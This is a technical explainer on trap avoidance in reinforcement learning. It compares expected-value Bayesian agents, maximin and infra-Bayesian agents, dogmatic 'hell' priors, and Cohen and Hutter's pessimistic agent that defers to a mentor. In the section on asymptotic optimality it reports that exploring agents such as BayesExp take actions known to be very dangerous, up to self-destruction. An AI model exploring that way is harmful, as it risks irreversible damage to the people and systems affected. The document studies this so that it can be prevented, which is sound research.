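# Pessimism and the maximin rule as protection against traps in Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents

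## Irreversible choices, priors and worst-case rules

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error how to earn reward. A trap is an action or state after which such an agent can never regain high reward. Death is a trap for an animal, and a crash is a trap for a self-driving car. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues remark in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that the car cannot compensate for the crash by driving superbly later. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about traps because the trial itself does the damage. An agent that discovers a cliff by stepping off it learns too late to use the knowledge, so whatever keeps it from the edge has to be in place beforehand.

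One family of proposals makes the agent assume the worst. Bayesian agents act on probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, and some researchers have designed them to be pessimistic about whatever they have not tried. Others work on infra-Bayesian agents, which may hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, and which judge each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. Researchers disagree about how much protection either design gives. The dispute is easiest to follow in two toy problems about doors, which need some definitions first.

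### Agents, environments and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The record of everything so far is its history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history. "Always pull the left lever" is a policy, and so is "pull whichever lever has given more reward so far, and toss a coin over ties". An environment, or world-model, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. A lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 at every pull is a simple environment. Because the rule may depend on the whole history, an environment can also contain a trap, such as a move after which the agent never receives any reward again, however high its rewards were before.

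To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The usual choice is the discounted value

V = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and, if chance is involved, one takes the expectation. The weights add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of the rewards and itself lies between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9 the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, and with γ = 0.999 only a thousandth, so a γ close to 1 stands for a long life in which no single step matters much. (Some of the infra-Bayesian literature, including Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, counts losses to be kept low instead of rewards to be kept high. The arithmetic is the same upside down.)

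### Acting on a prior

A Bayesian agent does not know its environment, so it cannot simply work out the best policy for it. It starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has any data. Suppose a lever pays out either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and the agent gives each hypothesis probability 0.5. After one payout, the agent uses Bayes' rule to multiply each probability by the chance of a payout under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The 80% hypothesis now has probability 0.8, which is called its posterior probability.

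Such an agent values a policy by averaging its values across environments, weighted by the posterior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average. Suppose the agent has one pull left, and a second lever certainly pays 0.6. The first lever's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the first. With many pulls left, the calculation would also include the value of what the agent might learn from each pull. Leike stresses that a Bayes-optimal agent does explore when its prior makes the information worth the reward it gives up.

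Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses the agent started with. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of them. Suppose the lever pays on every second pull, beginning with the second. Neither hypothesis is true, and the posterior for the generous one alternates between 0.2 and 0.5 forever. Leike assumes realizability and considers this a weak assumption if the hypotheses include a class as large as all computable environments. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, find it implausible for an agent acting in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. The two positions differ partly because Leike is describing an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, whereas Aryal and colleagues have in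 mind a list of hypotheses that a real machine could work through.

### Acting on a set

Sometimes an agent has no grounds for choosing one prior over another. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The standard way to represent it is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of any two of its members. For example, if an agent knows only that a bent coin lands heads between 30% and 60% of the time, its credal set contains one distribution for each probability of heads in that range.

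A credal set gives a range of expected values for a policy, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing. The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. With the bent coin, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a lowest expected value of 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on tails has a lowest expected value of 0.4, so an agent following the rule prefers the tails bet. If it is also offered a sure 0.45, it takes that instead of either bet.

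Aryal and colleagues contrast the Bayesian practice of combining hypotheses in a weighted mixture, which averages them, with taking their union, which assigns no weights and includes every member when finding the minimum. If the set has only one member, the maximin rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected value. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that the worst case can also be read as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks a distribution from the set associated with that action. The adversary is a way to calculate the worst case, so using the rule doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

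### One door

An agent sits in a room and earns 0.5 at every step it stays. The room has a door that locks behind anyone who goes through. After going through, the agent earns 1 per step forever in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. Nothing in the room indicates which environment the agent is in. The agent assigns probability p to the good one.

| Policy | Value in the good environment | Value in the bad environment | Average at probability p | Lowest value |
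|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 1 | 0 | p | 0 |
| Stay n steps, then enter | 0.5 + 0.5γⁿ | 0.5 − 0.5γⁿ | 0.5 + γⁿ(p − 0.5) | 0.5 − 0.5γⁿ |
| Never enter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Bayes-optimal agent maximizes the average in the fourth column. It enters at once if p is above 0.5 and never enters if p is below 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 it makes no difference.) The threshold does not depend on γ. Waiting doesn't help, because each step in the room gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. An agent with p = 0.51 therefore enters at once, despite a 49% chance of never receiving any reward again.

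Under the maximin rule, the agent compares policies by their lowest value across the two environments, shown in the last column, which does not depend on p. No policy can earn more than 0.5 in the bad environment, so no policy's lowest value can exceed 0.5, and only the policy of never entering reaches that figure. The maximin agent therefore stays in the room whatever the probabilities, even if good evidence supports a 99.9% probability for the good environment. Strictly, a credal set containing the two environments must also contain all mixtures of them. Adding these does not change any policy's lowest value, because a policy's value under a mixture is an average of its values in the two environments, which is never below the lower of the two.

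Regret is the usual measure of how much an agent loses by following its rule. It is the value lost compared with the best policy for the true environment. The agent that stays has regret 0.5 if the environment is good, and the agent that enters has regret 0.5 if the environment is bad.

### Two doors

In the second example, the agent must start by going through one of two doors, left or right, and either door locks behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 per step forever, and the agent has no sign of which is which. Leike uses the two possible environments, taken from Marcus Hutter's 2005 work, to show that the general reinforcement learning problem has no solution in the usual sense.

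The usual sense is learnability. A set of environments is a learnable class if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to 0 in every member of the set as γ approaches 1. This means that an agent with a long enough life does nearly as well as if it had known its environment from the start. Levers make up a learnable class because the agent can try all of them, go back to the best, and spread the losses from its experiments over the rest of its life. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the heuristic that a class will be learnable if no mistake made in a short period does too much harm in any of its environments.

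The two-door pair fails this test. Let q be the probability that a policy takes the left door. The agent has seen nothing when it chooses, so q is the same in both environments. If the left door is bad, the best possible value is 1 and the policy's expected value is 1 − q, so its regret is q. If the right door is bad, its regret is 1 − q. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. This holds for every policy and every γ, so no family of policies can bring both regrets to 0.

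(The one-door pair is not learnable either. There the two regrets always add up to 0.5, however long the agent waits and whether or not it tosses coins. But the room with one door does contain a safe option, and the maximin rule can find it; with two doors there is none to find.)

A Bayesian agent can still choose by taking the door that is more likely to be good. Gelb uses a prior of 0.4 for the environment where the left door is good and 0.6 for the one where the right door is good. The Bayes-optimal policy under that prior is to go right, which has an expected value of 0.6 and a regret of 1 if the left door is the good one.

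A longer life does not help the agent. After one step through either door, its posterior is certain about which environment it is in, but by then it has no choices left that the knowledge could improve. The levers, by contrast, all stay available after a bad pull. Kosoy quotes a textbook bound for a standard algorithm that keeps an optimistic estimate of each lever's reward and pulls the lever with the highest estimate. With k levers and rewards between −1 and +1, its total regret over N rounds is at most 8√(kN ln N) + 3k. For two levers, this bound is about 0.042 per round over a million rounds and less than 0.005 per round over a hundred million. Behind the wrong door, the agent loses 1 per round over either span.

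The prior also matters more when choices are irreversible. Gelb proves that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior that gives every member nonzero probability will learn it. Two Bayesians with quite different priors then end up doing about equally well. This doesn't follow when the doors are irreversible. An agent with p = 0.49 and an agent with p = 0.51 choose different doors at the first step, and neither can switch later, whatever evidence it sees.

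Most of learning theory avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways of doing this. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006), for example, considers only environments in which the best value is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. The other is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. A less obvious approach, which Plaut and colleagues criticise, is to compare the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent that has walked into the bad room counts as successful by that standard, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

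These assumptions are harmless in a video game, but Kosoy argues that they are unacceptable in surgery or in flying a spaceship, where nobody can restart the episode and a simulation may leave out an important detail. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) cite an earlier proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run, in every kind of environment, must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Something other than experience of the trap must therefore stop the agent's exploration early.

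### Four views and three questions

Researchers have proposed four sources for that restraint. The simplest is the agent's prior. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids a door if its prior makes the bad outcome likely enough, and on this view it needs no other safeguard. But Ebtekar and Cohen note that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected value under a prior favouring simple computable environments, may avoid traps or be led into them, depending on that prior.

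In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose an agent that applies the maximin rule to its most probable world-models, taking just enough of them to cover a fixed share of its posterior. The agent can also defer to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that chooses the action instead. Ebtekar and Cohen keep the mentor but replace the set of models with a single pessimistic prior. This prior allows for rewards far lower than any the agent will actually encounter, so ordinary maximisation of expected value makes the agent wary of the unfamiliar.

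An infra-Bayesian agent applies the maximin rule only to what it cannot model. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that its purpose is to deal with non-realizability. Its hypotheses are laws that partly constrain the environment, and the agent assumes the worst only about what they leave open.

The four views disagree on three questions. The first is whether worst-case reasoning keeps an agent out of traps without help from a mentor or some other source of knowledge. The second is whether an agent that starts from a credal set avoids depending on a prior, or depends on the choice of set in the same way. The third is whether an agent that assumes the worst can still do enough to be useful, given that the agent in the room with one door would stay there forever at 0.5.

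## The Bayesian view: the prior decides which risks are worth taking

A Bayes-optimal agent already weighs the chance of ruin against the chance of gain, as it does in the room with one door. On this view, any further pessimism counts the same danger twice.

Harsanyi (1975) gives a classic statement of the case. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* attacks the philosopher John Rawls's view that rational people would use the maximin rule to choose the basic institutions of their society. Suppose a New Yorker has two job offers. One is dull, badly paid and local. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago and starts tomorrow, so taking it means flying, with a small risk of a fatal crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so the maximin rule forbids the flight, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job. The same reasoning would forbid ever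 crossing a street, since that also carries a small risk of death.

This is the one-door example with better information. Suppose the poor job is worth 0.5, the excellent job 1 and death 0, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. Flying then has an average value of 0.999999. Someone who thinks death is far worse than 0 on this scale can lower its value and still maximise expected value. With death at −1,000, the flight is still worth taking whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 2,000. Harsanyi objects that maximin has no such threshold, because an unfavourable outcome determines the decision at any probability above zero. He grants that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where it roughly agrees with expected value.

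The flying example is an easy case for the Bayesian, because the odds of a crash come from millions of past flights, whereas nobody has gone through the door in the room and reported back. But the Bayesian can answer that this is a reason to think harder about the prior, since nothing can replace it. An agent facing the two doors has to choose without evidence, and if it goes left, it acts as if it had a prior favouring the left door, even if it never wrote one down.

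### What averaging guarantees

Marcus Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* formally supports this position with an early proof that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable class of environments. Suppose a rival policy has regret Δ when averaged over the environments using the agent's prior as weights. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest possible average regret, so its average is at most Δ. Regrets are never negative, so the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in an environment with prior weight w is at most Δ/w. If the rival's regrets all shrink to zero, Δ and Δ/w do too, and so does the Bayes-optimal policy's regret.

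The inequality gives no useful bound on regret in the two-door example. With equal weights on the two environments, every policy has an average regret of 0.5, so the bound Δ/w is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and regret can never exceed 1 anyway.

Hutter also proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a stronger version of the theorem, any policy that beats the Bayes-optimal one in some environments must lose at least as much in others, when gains and losses are weighted by the prior. For example, suppose the environment in the room with one door is good with probability 0.9. Compared with an agent that enters, one that refuses gains 0.5 in the bad environment and loses 0.5 in the good one. Weighted by the prior, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.45.

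Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal once the class contains all computable environments. For any two different policies, one can construct an environment that, from the point where they first act differently, gives the first a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0 forever. Plain Pareto optimality therefore rules out no policies. The stronger version does rule some out, but which ones it rules out depends on the weights.

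### A prior that punishes every departure

AIXI's prior measures an environment's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, as an upper bound on intelligence, if intelligence means expected reward over all computable environments with those same weights. But program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs.

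The choice of machine matters little for an agent that only predicts. Changing it adds at most a constant to the bound on the agent's errors, because the agent receives the same data whatever it believes, and those data eventually correct it. False beliefs are harder to correct in an agent that acts, because its beliefs determine which data it collects. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a "dogmatic prior".

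Leike and Hutter start with any prior that gives every computable environment some weight, and use those weights to average the environments into a single mixture, ξ. They then pick any computable policy π, however bad, such as "always pull the left lever", and define an environment ν that punishes departures from it. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the agent departs from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which they call hell.

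The new prior is a mixture that gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ the remaining ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, because ξ contains them all, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their posterior probabilities don't change. With ε = 0.1, the posterior probability of ν stays at about 0.909, even after a million steps.

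Continuing with π has the same value, V, under ν and ξ, because the two are identical as long as the agent follows π. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its average value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. This proves the theorem that, after any history in which the agent has followed π, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one if V is greater than ε.

A simple case shows how heavy the threat has to be. Suppose π is worth 0.1 and the best alternative would be worth 1 if there were no punishment. Let w be the weight of the punishing environment. Obeying is worth 0.1 and departing is worth (1 − w) × 1, so the agent obeys if w is above 0.9. In general the weight must exceed

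1 − (value of π) / (value of the best alternative).

The weight that the prior must give to hell falls as the chosen policy improves, so the theorem does not always need a prior as absurd-looking as one that gives hell 90%. If the policy is worth 0.5 and the alternative is worth 1, the required weight is 0.5, the same threshold as in the one-door example. If the alternative is worth only 0.6, a weight of just over one sixth is enough. A moderate weight on hell can therefore stop an agent that is doing tolerably well from looking for something better.

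A dogmatic prior can also do damage in safe worlds. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI keeps following it and averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, AIXI can also get stuck on any lever that gives some reward, because its prior includes hypotheses in which switching levers leads to hell, even though no lever actually does.

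The agent learns what its own policy earns, since it sees those rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) can therefore state the condition in terms of the real world. If π earns more than a little there, AIXI follows it forever, even when π is far from the best policy. The agent never learns the value of the actions it does not take.

A badly chosen prior can also frighten an agent into a trap. The policy π is arbitrary, so it can be "go through the door", with hell as the punishment for staying in the room. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal priors, AIXI's score, measured with the original weights, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

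The exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. If the agent considers only problems of this kind, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best one as the horizon grows without limit, whatever the prior weights. These problems can't contain a hell or any other real trap, so this exception doesn't help an agent that might meet one.

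Leike and Hutter regard the Turing machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, but unnaturalness is hard to define. Requiring that the chosen machine and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program would not exclude the dogmatic machine if π is simple. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, π and ε. The requirement also leaves open which machine to call standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution that his method needs does not exist. For now, designers have no formula for identifying unnatural machines and have to use their own judgement.

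### The agent that tries everything

When too little exploration keeps a bad prior in place, making the agent explore more can help, but it also exposes the agent to traps. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this problem to steering between Scylla and Charybdis, with "Bayesian paranoia" on one side and traps on the other. A theorem from 2020 shows how serious the risk of traps is.

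The theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to 0 with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average of the gap over time has to shrink to 0. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than vanishing regret because both versions measure the gap from the agent's current position, even if the agent is already in a trap.

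The exploration needed for asymptotic optimality is still enough to destroy the agent, according to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). The paper's No Heaven assumption is that, in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1, the level it would have with near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible when there is no longer any recognisable, recurring situation in which a fixed course of action would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

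Suppose the event is the agent's destruction. Either the agent is destroyed, or it ends up unable to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. A person or an autopilot that can no longer do anything fatal is safe but has lost most of its normal abilities. They point out that people can destroy themselves with just a pen, as staff in mental hospitals know.

The core of the proof is a lemma that, in any situation that keeps recurring, the agent must try every sequence of actions infinitely often. Suppose instead that it tries some sequence only twice. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the third try, and then gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable whenever the true one is, so the guarantee covers it. Because the agent never makes the third try, it cannot tell the two environments apart and behaves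 the same way in both. In the second environment, the agent could have achieved a value of 1 each time the situation recurred, but No Heaven keeps its actual value from approaching 1. This lasting gap contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

The rest is arithmetic. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent survives a hundred tries with probability 0.37 and a thousand with probability 0.00004. In the limit it survives with probability 0. (For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker: the event happens, or the opportunities for it become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's life.)

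The proof uses nearly the same construction as the dogmatic prior, but with the opposite outcome. Both involve an environment that matches the agent's experience until the agent takes a certain action, which leads to hell under the dogmatic prior and to heaven in the proof. The dogmatic agent avoids the action because its prior gives hell a high weight. An agent with the guarantee has to try the action however little weight it gives heaven, because the guarantee must hold in every environment, including the least plausible one. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an agent with the guarantee would have had to jump.

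The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and an agent might do a great deal of useful work first. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some computable environments from the start. But the known agents with the guarantee do explore in this way, even where No Heaven fails. One of them, BayesExp, starts exploring whenever it expects to learn enough, and Leike and Hutter note that this includes taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

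The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent is not guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the general result that if the hypotheses include all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal. At some point the agent judges that further exploration is not worth the expected loss of reward.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to the second action never giving a reward, and 0.25 to it giving 1 from the first step. Trying it once at the start, and returning to the safe action if it fails, has a value of at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. If it tries the second action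 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the best policy from then on is to keep taking the safe action.

The agent may be wrong. If the action starts giving reward at step 101, the agent never finds out and loses half of the available reward for the rest of its life. After showing what the alternative leads to, Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop.

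### What the prior leaves to the designer

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still maximize expected utility. Someone who believed that disobedience led to hell with probability 0.909 would be right to obey, and anyone who finds the dogmatic agent foolish is objecting to its belief. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. To a Bayesian, this accurately describes the agent's situation, since an agent that cannot experiment safely has only its initial beliefs to go on.

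The example of the two doors gives this point some support. If a fair coin, tossed after the agent commits itself, decides which door leads to the good room, there is just one environment. No policy can do better than 0.5 on average in it, so an agent that goes left has no regret. If the coin was instead tossed beforehand and nobody saw the result, there are two environments, and by the standards of learning theory no policy can succeed in both. The agent has the same information and the same prospects in either case. On the Bayesian view, the second case adds no failure, only a comparison with a better-informed agent.

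This defends the rule for using a prior, but a designer also needs to know which prior to use, and the theorems mostly show what can go wrong. Giving every computable environment some weight doesn't protect the agent, because the dogmatic prior does that too. Excluding all irreversible environments prevents the agent from being deterred by imaginary hells, but also from anticipating real ones. The designer has to decide how probable ruin is for untried actions, and can at least use the formula above to check how small a probability would stop the agent from trying something better.

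*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that the Bayes-optimal policy is also usually intractable to find. A working system will only approximate it, and a rough approximation could easily leave out the small probability of disaster on which the decision depends.

Outside evidence can make the agent's choices depend less on the prior. The punishing environment gives probability 0 to any reward after a departure from π, so a single record of someone who departed and received a reward would rule it out. The agent will never produce that record, but a designer can supply one or let a mentor explore, as Cohen and colleagues propose. Harsanyi's traveller uses the same kind of records when looking up the safety of air travel. Without such records, the designer has to choose the probability of ruin, and the agent may never collect the evidence that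 would correct it.

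## Cohen and Hutter's view: take the worst case over the plausible models

The agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 needs a less exact estimate of the probability of ruin. It updates its beliefs like any Bayesian, but it plans for the worst of the world-models that the evidence leaves plausible, ignoring their relative weights. As long as a model that predicts disaster is still among the plausible ones, it counts as much with 1% of the posterior as with 40%.

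Cohen and Hutter start from a simpler rule, in which the agent watches a mentor and takes only actions that the mentor has already taken from the same state. This may be enough for a weak agent in a small world. But in a complex world the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, and if the world changes over time, a previously safe action may no longer be safe. The agent therefore has to use its world-models to judge which new situations a precedent applies to.

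### How the agent chooses

The agent begins with a countable list of world-models and gives each a positive prior weight. The list can be infinite, and Cohen and Hutter have in mind something as large as all computable environments. At every step the agent goes through this procedure:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule and rank the world-models from heaviest to lightest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding models to a set until their total weight exceeds β, the pessimism level, which lies between 0 and 1.
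3. Find each policy's lowest expected value under any model in the set, and pick the policy whose lowest value is highest. Call that value Y, the pessimistic value.
4. Draw one world-model at random from the posterior, and one model of the mentor from a separate posterior over mentor-models. Work out X, the value of the mentor's policy if both draws are correct.
5. Draw a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the policy from step 3.

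Suppose five models have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. With β = 0.9, the agent plans for the worst of the first three, whose weights sum to 0.95. With β = 0.96, it also considers the fourth. The fifth can affect the plan only if β is at least 0.99.

In the room with one door, the agent has two models and gives the good one probability p. If p is above β, the set contains only the good model, and an agent following the policy from step 3 enters. If p is lower, the set contains the bad model, and the agent stays. For any β of at least 0.5, this moves the threshold for entering from 0.5 to β. With β = 0.9, an agent with p = 0.51 stays.

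This design partly answers Harsanyi's complaint about the traveller who may never fly. The agent guards against being wrong about the world by assuming the worst model in the set, but it still averages over chance within each model. If the chance of a crash is one in a million even under the worst model, the agent flies.

The sampling test in steps 4 and 5 determines when the agent asks for help. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent in the room has both models in its set, so Y = 0.5. If it draws the good environment and a mentor who walks through the door, then X = 1, and the agent defers if Z is below 0.5, which has probability 1/4. If it draws the bad environment with the same mentor, then X = 0 and it doesn't defer. The agent updates its beliefs about the mentor only on steps when it asks. If the mentor keeps choosing to stay, models of a mentor who walks through the door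 lose weight, and the agent asks less often.

The room with two doors shows why the agent also defers when Y is 0. With both models in the set, each door's lowest value is 0, so the maximin rule gives no reason to prefer either. A mentor who knows the right door will take it, though one who doesn't know has no advantage over the agent. A new agent with a rich list of models and a high β will usually be in the same position, because for any action it considers, some model in the set predicts zero reward forever. It therefore begins by watching the mentor.

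Cohen and Hutter give pseudocode for an approximate version of the agent, but the computation quickly becomes infeasible. To plan to within 0.01 of the best value with γ = 0.9, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead. With only two actions and two possible responses at each step, there are 4⁴⁴ possible futures, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only when the model class is very simple, and offer it as a design for practical systems to approximate.

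### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0. Both results hold with probability 1 and for any β below 1.

The results assume realizability. They also assume that the mentor's true policy is on the list of mentor-models and that the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The agent can consider a reward of 0 possible, but it will never receive one. So once its models predict its own rewards well, it knows of a policy with a positive pessimistic value, and the rule about Y = 0 stops applying.

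The proof relies on the fact that, in Bayesian prediction, each world-model either loses its posterior weight or has its predictions of what the agent will see, given how the agent actually behaves, converge to the truth. Eventually every model in the set predicts accurately what follows from the agent's own behavior. Suppose the mentor's policy were still better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. At those steps the agent would have at least a fixed chance of deferring, so it would defer for k steps in a row often enough to learn where the mentor's next k actions lead. If the extra reward came within those k steps, the pessimistic policy would take the same actions. The mentor's advantage would therefore have to lie more than k steps ahead, for every k. Discounting rules this out because distant rewards carry too little weight. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 50 steps ahead carry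 only about 0.5% of the total weight.

These guarantees allow the agent to keep querying forever, even though the probability of a query goes to 0. If the agent asked with probability 1/t at step t, it would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and would never stop. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent catches up. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in general environments were bounds on prediction error, and traps make regret bounds impossible there. Ebtekar and Cohen count the missing convergence rates and the restriction to a single mentor among the weaknesses of the 2020 design.

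The result also compares the two policies from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap trivially matches its mentor, who would be stuck there too. Guaranteeing that the agent avoids traps requires a separate theorem.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories, each ending with an action, and the event happens when the agent's history enters the set. "The agent has just pressed the red button" is an event. So is "the agent has just taken an action that will probably cause a fire within a year", even if nobody notices the danger until the fire starts.

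For any such event E, let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. It resembles the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that the zero reward follows an unprecedented event instead of a departure from a chosen policy.

As with the dogmatic prior, nothing the agent sees before the punishment can change the ratio between the two weights. Cohen and Hutter call this ratio c_E. If the prior gives μ_E a thousandth of the weight of μ, then c_E = 0.001 until E happens.

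The models outside the agent's set have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set if its posterior weight is above 1 − β. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a lowest value of 0, because μ_E predicts only zeros from that point. If some other policy has a positive lowest value, the agent prefers it. If no policy does, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses. The agent doesn't cause E itself in either case.

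The weight of μ_E might still fall too low. Its ratio to the weight of μ is fixed, so this can happen only if μ loses weight too. Even a true model can lose weight when a run of unlucky data fits other models better. Cohen and Hutter bound this risk with Doob's martingale inequality. If μ is true, the chance that its posterior weight ever drops to 1/c of its prior weight is at most 1/c. The inverse of the weight behaves like the price of a share in a fair market, where the expected future price always equals the current one. If the price rose by a factor of c with probability above 1/c, a trader could buy the share, sell it after that rise, and profit on average, which a fair market doesn't allow.

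Together these steps give the theorem. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either E never happens, or the mentor takes the action that first makes it happen. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. Since c_E is the weight of μ_E divided by that of μ, the product c_E w(μ) is simply the prior weight of μ_E.

Suppose w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. The prior weight of μ_E is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that this weight ever falls to a twentieth of its initial value, or 5 in 10 million, is at most 5%. So 1 − β must be at most 5 in 10 million, which makes β at least 0.9999995. Even at β = 0.99, the formula gives a lower bound of −999 on the probability, which guarantees nothing.

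A plain Bayesian that earns 0.5 now and could earn 1 after E avoids E only if the threat has a weight above 0.5, as in the one-door example. The pessimistic agent here avoids E if the threat has any weight above 5 in 10 million. The designer must still choose a prior that gives μ_E enough weight for the chosen β, but that prior no longer has to make disaster likely.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and then using the posterior as the new prior. This can raise one factor in the bound, the weight w(μ). If the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5, then 1 − β can be fifty times larger, at 25 in a million. The other factor, c_E, stays the same, because no amount of data without E can distinguish μ from μ_E. Ebtekar and Cohen regard the bound's dependence on the environment's complexity as a further weakness. A prior that favours simple programs gives a complicated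 environment a small w(μ).

### What the theorem covers

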